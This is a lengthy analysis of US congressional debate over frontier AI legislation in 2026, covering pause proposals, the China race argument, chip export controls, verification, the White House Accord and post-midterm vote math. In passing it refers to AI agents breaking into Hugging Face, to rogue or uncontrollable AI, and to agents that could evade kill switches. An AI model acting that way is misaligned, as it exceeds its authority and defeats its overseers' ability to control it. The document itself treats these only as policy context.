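Guthrie has only said that he supports a kill switch. Lawler's bill is the mildest in the table. It directs the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish standards and best practices, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026).

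The table covers ten of the roughly 270 Republicans in Congress. Others may have signed on to some of these bills, but the pattern is fairly clear. There is a left–right alliance for protecting children and a smaller one for testing and liability. There is no sign of elected Republicans joining an alliance for a ban or a general pause.

Hawley could in principle move further. He supported licensing in 2023, but his later bills are weaker, and he has called S. 2938 "pretty modest". In September 2026 he said the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted to put "a little more process around it". This suggests he wants to make an existing practice permanent, which is much less than making superintelligence a crime.

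### The free-market reply

Hawley is still unusual in his party. Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, favors what he calls a "light-touch" approach. In September 2025 he introduced a deregulatory framework for AI (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025, *September 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). It included the SANDBOX Act, which would create a federal program for companies to experiment with AI under relaxed rules. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, has proposed writing federal preemption of state AI laws into statute, according to Legisletter.

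Free-market Republicans argue that rules written in a panic will do more harm than they prevent. Reason applied its argument about the cost of precautions to both of Hawley's September 2025 bills, and warned that Republican support for them could signal a willingness to regulate the industry further. Both bills would impose costs, but these differ greatly. Under the AI LEAD Act, a small company could face claims over emotional distress from anyone who used its chatbot, while S. 2938 would apply only to developers that can afford to train the largest models.

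Tillis offered a more thoughtful version in September 2026. He rejected Trump's claim that the danger was a hoax, but thought regulation should start with the industry. He wanted companies to start "a kind of Manhattan Project" to work out how to regulate themselves and what should happen to firms that broke the rules, after which Congress "could codify some of them". The proposal addresses Congress's lack of expertise, since few members understand how to test a frontier model, but it also lets the AI companies, which Hawley trusts least, write the first draft of the rules.

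House Speaker Mike Johnson said that week that the companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate," and that they should slow down if they wanted to. But a company that slows down alone may lose to its rivals, which is why AI company employees had asked the government in July to help build the tools for a coordinated slowdown. Johnson opposes a government order to slow down, and Hawley opposes the antitrust exemption that companies might need to agree on a slowdown themselves.

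## The objection that slowing down would hand the lead to China

Johnson opposed a government slowdown partly because of China. At a press conference on September 15, 2026, he said Congress could not impose a moratorium on AI "because then we will lose our edge to China", Roll Call reported.

This is in tension with Johnson's view that companies should slow down if they want to. If American companies stopped for six months, Chinese rivals would gain the same six months whether or not Congress had ordered the stop. He could reply that companies can end a voluntary pause as soon as China catches up, while a law is much harder to undo.

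Many Republicans agree with him about China. Joni Ernst told the Rogue AI hearing on September 30, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." She wanted stronger safeguards while development continued. President Trump, who now calls all AI "superintelligence", said a week earlier that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

Some Democrats share the worry. Blumenthal made a version of the objection in May 2023, when he called a moratorium unrealistic, and Mark Warner repeated it in 2026, when he dismissed a halt to data centers. At the Rogue AI hearing, Gary Peters of Michigan said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place". Liu reported that Peters feared slowing down would put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not accept similar limits. This suggests that an agreement with China could answer his objection.

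Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. A halt passed by Congress would bind only Americans.
2. China would not stop.
3. The lead would therefore pass to China.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse than the risk of continuing.

### Would a halt bind only Americans?

Congress can't order a company in Beijing to stop training a model, but it can restrict what that company gets from the United States, most importantly chips. Sanders's data center bill and the Sanders–Casar bill would both do this through export controls.

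An American halt might also slow Chinese companies indirectly. Developers who are behind can study the leaders' products and published methods, and American companies have accused Chinese rivals of training models on the outputs of American ones. If American companies stopped, Chinese companies would have to find the next improvements themselves, though nobody knows how much this would slow them.

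One risk of a halt is that researchers and investors could move to countries without one. A short pause would give them little reason to leave, but a permanent ban would give them more.

### Would China refuse to stop?

Xi Jinping has publicly asked for more caution than Trump. When they met at the White House on September 24, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI "under human control" while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). At their November 19 meeting in Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, and Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

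These statements weaken the claim that China would reject any limit, but they don't show that it would accept a halt. Any government can endorse "human control" without giving anything up, and the country in second place has an interest in rules that slow the leader. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that in September China was courting other countries with open-source AI. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so that effort is hard to reconcile with a plan to stop.

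At the Rogue AI hearing, Ruben Gallego challenged what he called "this whole China hypothesis." He asked why a country that "has severely restricted the internet and social media" would let AI agents operate unchecked in its tightly controlled economy and society.

Gallego's argument is good evidence that China would regulate how people use AI, but weaker evidence that it would stop building more powerful models. A government that wants control might expect superintelligence to give it more, and might trust its own engineers too much. So Ernst may well be right that China wouldn't pause just because the United States did. But with Trump opposed to global rules, Washington has not tested whether China would join a mutual pause.

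### How quickly could China take the lead?

Trump said in September that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot", Roll Call reported. The best Chinese models available in late 2026 were some months behind the best American ones. The actual gap could be larger or smaller, because developers do not release all their models. In November, for example, Anthropic had an internal model that was well ahead of any it sold.

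The size of the gap determines how long a pause the United States could afford. Suppose China is eight months behind and keeps improving at the same speed while American companies stop:

- After a six-month American pause, China would still be two months behind.
- After a 12-month pause, it would be four months ahead.
- After a permanent American ban, it would eventually take the lead unless it stopped too or ran short of chips.

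Johnson's objection is therefore strong against a permanent ban that only the United States adopts, and against the Sanders–Casar pause, which has no fixed end date. It is much weaker against the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter, and it barely applies to audits or incident reports. Members who say the American lead is large have less reason to fear a short pause.

China's supply of chips could widen or narrow the gap. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The most advanced chip China could buy with a license was Nvidia's second-tier H200. Bessent was defending his administration's chip policy, so he had a reason to play down China's progress. He also said China had ordered few H200s because it was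 trying to build its own chips. If it succeeds, American export controls will lose much of their power.

A shortage of chips limits how many experiments Chinese companies can run while developing a model and how many copies of it they can run afterwards. The second limit could matter more if AI agents take over AI research, since a company with ten times as many chips could run roughly ten times as many agents. Therefore, even if a Chinese model equaled the best American one, China would not necessarily lead in automated research.

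### Would a Chinese lead be worse than losing control?

People who make the objection often don't say why a Chinese lead would be harmful, but they fear that China would use better AI to gain a military advantage, attack American computer systems or strengthen censorship at home and abroad. Bessent said a technological lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were already using in cyberattacks.

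Those dangers are serious, but they depend on whoever builds the most powerful AI being able to control it. If nobody can control superintelligence, it matters much less which country builds it first.

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on June 25, 2025, titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". The committee's Republican chair, John Moolenaar of Michigan, presented AI as a contest that the United States had to win. But the senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, warned of a "rogue AI army" and said that nobody should release American or Chinese AI until people knew it was safe. He was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values.

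Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether any country, including the United States, could lose control of an AI system and create an independent actor that every country would have to deal with. If so, neither halting nor winning the race would by itself make Americans safe, because China could still lose control of its systems after an American halt, and a winning American system could also escape.

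Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the committee that his company expected truly transformative AI by the end of 2026. He asked for tighter chip controls and federal testing of models. Anthropic would benefit from tighter controls on its Chinese competitors, but the two requests made sense together, because a country that is further ahead has more time to test.

Members of Congress rarely say how they would weigh the danger of anyone losing control of AI against the danger of China taking the lead. Suppose that a pause would reduce the chance of the first from 10% to 6% but raise the chance of the second from 10% to 30%. The second risk would rise by five times as much as the first fell, so the pause would be worth it only if a Chinese lead were less than a fifth as bad as a loss of control.

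Someone who thinks a loss of control would kill everyone could easily accept that, but someone who thinks it would resemble the Hugging Face break-in would not. These percentages are invented. Real estimates vary widely, which helps explain why Ernst and Sanders can agree about China's ambitions and still disagree about a pause.

### Sanders, Reagan and Gorbachev

Sanders responds to this objection by arguing that the United States should negotiate with China. He has compared such negotiations to the nuclear talks between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, who reached an agreement although their countries were enemies. When he and Casar unveiled the ban, Sanders urged Trump to work with Xi on limits, including a ban on superintelligence.

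He held an event with American and Chinese scientists in April 2026 to show that experts in both countries see the same danger. The Chinese scientists probably would not have taken part if their government had strongly objected, so the event is modest evidence that China tolerates this discussion. It is weak evidence that China would sign a treaty, because scientists do not make that decision.

In 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty banning an entire class of land-based missiles. The two countries destroyed almost 2,700 of them by 1991, and inspectors from each side visited the other's bases and monitored a missile factory. The treaty is a good precedent for agreement between rivals who don't trust each other, though it is less reassuring for a permanent ban, since the United States left in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. Opponents of a pause can also point out that Reagan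 negotiated after a large military buildup, so he had something to trade.

The United States and the Soviet Union were also fairly evenly matched in nuclear weapons, whereas China trails the United States in AI. A mutual halt today would keep China in second place, and Xi might demand access to better chips in return. Many of the members of Congress who want a deal with China would oppose giving it that access.

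### Could the two countries check on each other?

Ro Khanna of California, now the senior Democrat on the House China committee, has proposed that the United States and China agree on "basic inspections and safety standards." This would be an easier first step than a ban because neither country would have to stop development. American officials could learn whether Chinese developers test their models properly, and both governments could practice inspecting data centers before they had to rely on inspections to enforce a halt.

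Unlike missile inspectors, who could count missiles, AI inspectors would need to count chips and also find out what the chips were being used for. The difficulty would depend on the size of the training run.

An H200 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second in a number format often used for training, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. A training run of 10^26 operations over three months would therefore need about 32,000 of these chips, which would use around 22 megawatts before counting cooling and other equipment. A site of that size would be fairly hard to hide from satellites or from anyone with access to electricity records. A run of 10^25 operations, the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill, would need only about 3,200 chips. These could fit inside an ordinary data center, where an outsider couldn't tell a banned training run from legal work.

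Inspectors would probably have to enter data centers and examine records of how the chips had been used. Companies and governments would worry that the inspectors might steal secrets. Engineers could design equipment that reports the amount of training without revealing the model, but "Pacing the Frontier", which AI employees signed, asks for help building such tools, which suggests that they are not ready. Secret projects get harder to detect every year because more efficient training requires fewer chips.

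Imperfect verification would still be enough if it exposed cheating before the cheating decided the race. If the United States were eight months ahead and inspectors could detect a secret project within three months, American companies could resume work before China overtook them. They would need to keep their chips and staff ready during the pause, which would be expensive.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

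Members of Congress pressed Trump to raise AI safety with Xi. Gregory Meeks, Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs led 26 House Democrats in urging AI diplomacy with China in *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026), which House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats published five days before Xi arrived in Washington. Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues separately asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi on guardrails and global standards for developing, testing and using frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.

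Trump and Xi agreed to much less during the state visit of September 23 to 25. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, listed AI seventh. The two countries would hold an AI Dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The next exchange would take place in November.

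China and the US had already held a first dialogue on AI as part of the trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry's list set no limit on how powerful AI could become and did not mention inspections or common standards.

The two governments described the dialogue in different words. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence". The Chinese list called it AI. Trump's wording could mislead a reader into thinking that the two countries had opened talks on AI that surpasses humans, when they had agreed to talk about AI in general.

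Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The channel could still be useful if, for example, American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company without orders. Officials could explain that it was not a deliberate attack, which might prevent retaliation. But the officials would first have to know about the break-in, and OpenAI was slow to notice the one at Hugging Face.

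The channel may have existed formally but not in practice for some time. On November 11, Bessent still hoped to build a way for the two countries to notify each other of risks, and to exchange standards for testing models, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026).

Eight days later in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent. This was broader than a November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. The new agreement restricts only military uses of AI, so it does not limit what companies can build. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

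These meetings gave both sides of the debate in Congress a little support. They showed that China would discuss the risks of AI, which counts against the claim that diplomacy is hopeless. But two summits in two months produced no limit on AI development, so a member who votes for an American halt can't yet assume that China would follow.

### Why members agree on chips

Export controls let a member of Congress oppose China without supporting an unrestrained race. If China can't get enough advanced chips, its companies will fall further behind, and American companies will have more time to test their models or to pause. A member who doesn't want a pause can support the same controls to help the United States win the race.

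Moolenaar supports them for that second reason. On November 16, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely, such as by renting computing power from a data center abroad. He said the rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). In June, he had backed a bipartisan bill to protect the chip controls, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026).

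Elissa Slotkin made the case for slowing down by pairing her pause with a stop to chip sales to China. This is probably the best reply to Johnson from a supporter of a pause, because it addresses the Chinese side of the race without waiting for a treaty. Popli reported that Slotkin modeled her proposed joint committee on the one that oversaw atomic energy from 1946. Such a committee could keep checking whether the pause was causing the United States to lose its lead.

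But the ban on sales would probably achieve little by itself. In the second quarter of 2026, H200 sales in China brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data center revenue, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). China also gets computing power through smuggled chips and rented data centers, and it is trying to make more of its own chips. Slotkin's pause would be safer if the government also closed those routes, ideally before American companies stopped.

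Chip controls also strain diplomacy. The Chinese government said that bills of this kind would "severely undermine the international economic and trade order". Trump could offer to ease the controls in exchange for inspections, but Democratic leaders have objected to him using them as a bargaining chip. Chuck Schumer said in September that Trump was the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls". Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts wanted Congress to set the policy by law, without the involvement of technology executives. A law would make it harder for Trump to trade the controls for soybean purchases, but also for a later president to trade them for a halt to the race.

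#### Nvidia under questioning

By early December, members of both parties were angry at Nvidia over the smuggling of its chips into China. A House Republican chair accused the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of "willful blindness" after 12 hours of questioning, and said Huang had "recanted" his position on smuggling (Curi, 2026, *Willful blindness*).

On December 3, Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee, where senators asked about smuggling and about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. The committee's Republican chair, Tim Scott of South Carolina, said "our national security was jeopardized". Warren, its senior Democrat, accused Huang of spending years raising profits at the expense of national security, and asked why the government had let him do it (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).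 Nvidia has said the Chinese military did not buy its chips.

The affair made tighter controls more popular. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* described Republicans joining Democrats in promising to act. The affair also weakened one argument for a treaty, because a government that loses track of chips made by an American company would struggle to count those in Chinese data centers.

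#### The chip provisions in the defense bill

Two bipartisan chip bills have a better chance of becoming law than most AI bills, because senators attached them to the defense authorization bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican who chairs the Armed Services Committee, agreed to include Tom Cotton's bill in a large package of amendments that also contains a bill from Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican.

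Cotton's bill would require advanced chips to have a way of reporting their location. Exporters would have to notify the government if someone diverted a chip from its intended destination or tampered with it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar bill 42–0 in March. Tracking could also eventually help inspectors verify an agreement on AI, since they would need to know where the chips are. Tracking would do little about chips that China makes itself.

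Ricketts wrote his bill with Schumer, Andy Kim and Jim Risch, an Idaho Republican. It covers the machines that make chips. American officials would ask allied countries to keep these machines out of adversaries' chip factories. If an ally refused, they would apply American controls to its companies. The Dutch government objected on behalf of ASML, which makes some of the most important machines. If the bill worked, it could slow China for longer than a ban on chip sales, because China would find it harder to replace American chips with its own. It could also anger the allies whose help the United States would need to enforce any limit on AI.

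Industry groups lobbied hard against both bills, though Anthropic was an exception to the industry's opposition. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google, wrote to congressional leaders that Cotton's bill would reinforce the idea that people cannot trust American products. Buyers abroad may indeed dislike chips that report their location to the United States. But companies that cite competition with China to oppose limits on their own research weaken their own argument if they also oppose limits on what China can buy.

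In late September, the defense bill was stalled until after the midterm elections, so Democrats used Xi's visit to demand separate votes on the chip bills. Neither bill had become law when Huang testified in December. Even if the Senate passes the package, negotiators from the two chambers could remove the chip provisions from the final text. In 2025, they removed the GAIN AI Act, a Senate provision that would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before selling advanced chips to China.

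## How party leaders, committees and the White House decide what gets a vote

Congress could attach the chip bills to the defense bill it passes every year, but the frontier AI bills had to pass on their own. By early December 2026, neither chamber had held a roll-call vote on any of the main bills to test, license, slow or ban frontier AI, so most members had never had to take a position on one.

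Congress has enacted one provision that mentions AGI. It is in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 and orders the Pentagon to set up a steering committee to study advanced AI and plan how the military will use and oversee it. The provision does not limit what companies may build.

### Johnson and the House floor

The Speaker largely decides which bills the House votes on. On September 13, five days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation" with burdensome rules, Solender reported. The House was due to leave in two weeks for a recess that would last until after Election Day, so Johnson could put the matter off for two months by refusing to act before then.

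The eleven AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer were still waiting for a floor vote in mid-September.

House members can bypass the Speaker with a discharge petition, which forces a bill to the floor once 218 members sign it. Democrats held 214 House seats going into Election Day, judging by the gains reported in ABC News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). If all of them had signed a petition for the FRONTIER Act, it would have needed four Republican signatures, and the bill had three Republican sponsors.

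A bill normally has to spend 30 legislative days in committee before members can file a discharge petition to force a vote on it, and only days when the House meets count. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced FRONTIER in late July, shortly before the August break, so it had almost no chance of reaching 30 days before the election. Many Democrats also disliked the bill's override of state laws, and Republicans who sign a petition against their own Speaker can expect to be punished for it.

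By September 28, the only AI action Congress could plausibly take before the election was a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

### Thune, Cruz and Cantwell in the Senate

John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was more open to legislation than Johnson and was writing a bill himself in separate talks with Amy Klobuchar. It built on a bill they had gotten through committee in the previous Congress, according to Roll Call. That earlier bill relied heavily on companies certifying their own compliance, and it never got a floor vote, although Democrats controlled the Senate at the time.

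On September 15, Thune called the new bill the "right approach" but wasn't sure it would get "any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso of Wyoming, said he didn't see a solution that was "going to have a vote", citing the short time left and other priorities.

Thune's main problem was probably getting 60 votes, since a majority leader can usually find floor time for his own bill. With 53 Republicans, he needed seven Democrats. He would have needed 12 if he had lost five Republicans who opposed new regulation.

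Ted Cruz was working on the same bill. As chair of the Commerce Committee, he also decided whether it would get a markup. In September he said the committee was "working hard" on one. "The question is, do we get bipartisan agreement?" he added. Republicans had a majority on the committee and could have approved a bill without Democratic votes, but a party-line bill would very likely have failed on the floor.

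Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, had given Thune and Klobuchar feedback in the past but was not part of the September talks. She opposed a light-touch approach and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. In a floor speech that day, she asked for strong federal standards, independent testing and "real safeguards".

Cantwell's conditions left room for a deal in which Republicans got a national standard and Democrats got strict rules. But Cruz wanted to avoid strict rules, and he had less to offer Cantwell than a chair normally would, because the election was seven weeks away and a Democratic victory would probably give her his job. Waiting was a reasonable risk for her, and it worked, but it left the companies without new federal rules in the meantime.

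#### No common Democratic plan

Divisions among Democrats were an obstacle, as were Republican leaders. When Obernolte and Trahan published their first draft in June, some Democrats wanted to compromise with Republicans, others wanted sweeping regulation, and a leading House Democrat undercut the draft, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). In September, Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing on AI, although part of his caucus disliked the bill.

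Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found that Democrats generally favored heavier regulation than Republicans, but members were "all over the map", even within their own parties. A minority that agrees on one bill can at least bargain for it, but Johnson and Thune faced separate requests for a kill switch, audits, federal testing, liability and a ban, and could turn down each one without opposing most of Congress at once.

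Solender suggested that large bipartisan laws now tend to follow crises. His example was the Congress that met after the January 6 attack and during the COVID pandemic, which passed major laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns. The connection is fairly loose, since neither crisis had much to do with infrastructure or guns. Still, the break-in at Hugging Face killed nobody and hardly affected most voters, so it was a weak test of what Congress would do after an AI disaster.

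### Trump's opposition and the White House Accord

President Trump gave Republican leaders another reason to hold back. On September 14, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them. In another post, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president.

His question has at least two good answers. The executives may believe their own warnings, or they may expect regulation to hurt smaller rivals more than it hurts them. Either would explain their behavior without a hoax, though the second supports his suspicion of their motives.

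Trump also wrote that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. He was partly right, because his Commerce Department had shut down two Anthropic models. But it did so under a law that Congress wrote to control exports, and Paul Ohm's testimony on hacking statutes suggests that criminal law would often fail when nobody intended the crime.

The president has no formal say over which bills get a vote, but a likely veto still matters. Leaders don't want to use scarce floor time on a bill that won't become law, and a Republican who votes for such a bill annoys the president without getting a law passed.

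#### What the companies promised

On September 15, Johnson said he and Trump were "summoning" the leaders of AI companies to the White House. Two weeks later, the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on AI in general. The Associated Press described the Accord as a promise to "self-police", the word Johnson had used, and reported that Trump had promised not to limit AI development.

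On December 3, 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the auditors could start work a month before the standards are settled.

Outside audits are also a central part of FRONTIER, so the White House accepted one of the main ideas in the bills. But under FRONTIER, a company that broke its promise could be fined up to $1 million a day, while a company that ignored a voluntary commitment would risk embarrassment and the president's anger. The risk of angering the president may be considerable under Trump, but only as long as he continues to care, and a new developer that never signed would have no commitment to keep.

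#### Whether members accepted it as a substitute

The Accord suited Johnson, who had been saying that the companies could regulate themselves. Republican leaders could cite it as evidence that something was being done, without holding a vote.

Members who were writing bills still pursued legislation after the Accord. The day after the signing, Josh Hawley went ahead with his Rogue AI hearing, where Andy Kim said voluntary commitments were no longer enough. Hawley and Chris Murphy announced their liability bill the next day. Trahan's revision, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act followed in November and December. Celeste Maloy's support for the SAFE AI Act shows that at least one House Republican also wanted more than the Accord.

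### The midterms and the votes needed in 2027

Democrats won both chambers on November 3, 2026. They will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats, ABC News reported. By December 4, they had won 260 of the 435 House seats, with two races undecided, according to *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years* (Lee, 2026). Republicans had at least 173.

If every member votes and every Democrat supports a bill, the numbers for the new Congress are as follows:

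| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 260 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

The undecided seats, both in Louisiana, were heading to December runoffs. If Democrats won both, they would need 28 House Republicans, instead of 30, to override a veto.

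In the House, it would take 43 Democrats to block a bill that their leaders supported and Republicans opposed. Michele Swers, a professor of government at Georgetown University, told Lee that small groups within a party can "wield a lot of influence" when majorities are narrow. With a majority this large, it is harder for Democrats who want to protect AI companies to block a bill, and for supporters of a ban to hold out for something stronger than audits.

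The estimate that a pause would need four Republican senators assumes that no Democrat opposes it. If six Democratic senators did, its supporters would need ten Republicans. No Republican in Congress is known to support a general pause. In the current Congress, Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and John Kennedy have all supported some kind of rule for advanced AI, but they backed different bills.

A permanent ban is much further away. At least three members had publicly supported one by late 2026, so its supporters could be as many as 215 votes short of a House majority, and a ban would also have to pass the Senate.

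#### The veto

As long as Trump opposes a bill, its sponsors need 67 senators and 290 representatives to override a veto. Even if every non-Republican voted for the bill, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 30 in the House. The Senate is the harder chamber, because 11 is a quarter of its 44 Republicans, while 30 is about a sixth of the Republicans in the House.

Democrats could try to lower the Senate's threshold for ending debate from 60 votes to a simple majority, which they already have. This would matter mainly for a bill that Trump was willing to sign, or after he leaves office in January 2029, because the Constitution requires a two-thirds vote to override a veto and no Senate rule can change that.

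Sponsors could also attach AI rules to a bill that Trump would find hard to veto, such as the annual defense bill. He vetoed one in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal the legal immunity of websites, but Congress overrode him by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. Many Republicans defied him to save the defense bill, but that is only modest evidence that they would do the same to save an AI provision inside it. They could more easily ask negotiators to remove the provision, as happened to the GAIN AI Act in 2025.

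Trump might change his mind, so his past statements are an imperfect guide to what he would sign. He has already accepted voluntary outside audits, and a worse incident than the one at Hugging Face could make a veto politically damaging. He wrote that it would be "very hard" to work with Chuck Schumer, but a week later, when Democrats reelected their leader, he said Schumer "deserves it".

#### What Democrats can do without his signature

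Committee chairs can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's consent. Sam Altman declined Hawley's invitation in September. A Democratic chair could subpoena him in 2027, although a company can fight a subpoena in court. Congress could use hearings and subpoenas to learn much more about the models companies use internally, the subject on which several of the bills are weakest.

AI will compete with other subjects for the new majority's attention. The Democrats' agenda for their first 100 days includes reversing Medicaid cuts and restoring health insurance tax credits, and they plan to investigate how Trump and his family have become richer. ABC News reported that Tom Suozzi, a centrist Democrat from New York, wanted his party to spend 75% of its time on affordability and 25% on accountability.

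Sponsors of AI bills can reply that voters cared about the subject. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. This is evidence that AI mattered in the election, but because the question combined AI with data centers, voters angry about their electricity bills would have given the same answer as those afraid of superintelligence. Congress could satisfy the voters concerned about electricity bills without regulating AI models.

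### Schumer's return as majority leader

Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, made AI an issue in the contest to lead the Senate when he challenged Schumer after the election. He complained that the Senate "moves like a glacier" compared with the risks of AI. He wanted mandatory safeguards, liability for AI companies, and new procedures to keep bills that powerful companies oppose from stalling indefinitely, according to Popli (2026), in *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*.

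On November 19, John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to both candidates and asked for a "day-one plan for responsible regulation". In the letter (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026), he suggested outside evaluation of models and clear rules for AI companies. He also wanted the Senate to "consider banning Recursive Self-Improvement", so that AI systems could not advance on their own beyond human control.

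Van Hollen responded within days, saying that Congress should prohibit recursive self-improvement that could let AI agents evade kill switches and other human controls (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). He also wanted mandatory independent evaluation of the leading companies.

A prohibition of this kind would come close to what the campaigners want without defining superintelligence, because it targets how companies hope to build it. But Van Hollen's version is narrower than Hickenlooper's. Under it, a company could automate its research and argue that its kill switches still worked, and regulators would have to show that the next generation of models could evade them. Hickenlooper only asked colleagues to consider the idea, and neither proposal was a bill.

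Schumer's office was less specific. A spokesperson told Newsweek that Schumer had been working for months with incoming committee chairs to "hit the ground running" in January. The goal was comprehensive legislation on the risks to national security, workers and consumers "while keeping America at the forefront of innovation". The statement did not mention a pause or loss of control.

Schumer won 38 to 12 in a secret ballot on December 1, according to ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). The vote is weak evidence of how Democratic senators would vote on AI, because the contest was mostly about the party's general direction and whether it needed a new leader. Bernie Sanders and Elissa Slotkin, the best-known Senate supporters of a ban and a pause, had both backed Van Hollen.

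Hickok and Rotenberg worried that Schumer would repeat the closed-door meetings of 2023. Both work at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group that had objected to the meetings at the time. They called the secrecy a "consequential mistake" because the public could not see how the Senate was making AI policy. Three years after the meetings began there was still no law, so Schumer can hardly claim that privacy made agreement easier. Private briefings do have some value, because senators can admit what they don't understand.

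### Proposals for new committees

AI falls under many committees. S. 2938 went to Commerce, Hawley's chatbot bill went to Judiciary, and the Banking Committee looked into Nvidia's chip sales. Several members therefore want a body that deals only with AI.

| Body | Who proposed or founded it | What it could do | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate select committee | Luján, Gallego, Hickenlooper | Investigate and hold hearings | Might not be able to advance bills |
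| House select committee | Lieu | The same in the House | Might not be able to advance bills |
| Joint committee | Slotkin, Van Hollen | Bring both chambers together on one bill | Needs both chambers to create it |
| House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus | Whitesides, Beyer, Moran | Help members agree on bills | Has no formal powers |

#### A select committee in either chamber

On September 29, Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, called for a bipartisan Senate select committee on AI (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). The same month, Ruben Gallego asked Senate leaders for a select committee to examine national security, jobs, children, privacy, civil rights, elections, infrastructure and energy (Office of Senator Gallego). A committee that covered all of those subjects might devote few of its hearings to superintelligence.

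The Senate can create such a committee without the House or the president. Its powers would depend on the resolution that set it up. The Senate Intelligence Committee, which is formally a select committee, can send bills to the floor, but many other select committees can only investigate and recommend. Opponents could filibuster the resolution, so Democrats might need the same four Republicans.

In late November, Senate Democrats were still debating the best way to act quickly, according to Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026). The chairs of existing committees are the most likely to object to a select committee. Cantwell has waited two years to run Commerce and published her own AI framework in October, so she would have little reason to give up the subject. Hickenlooper tried to reassure the chairs by writing that the new committee would "complement" their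 work. But if it couldn't advance bills, it would have no way to move one that a chair wanted to block.

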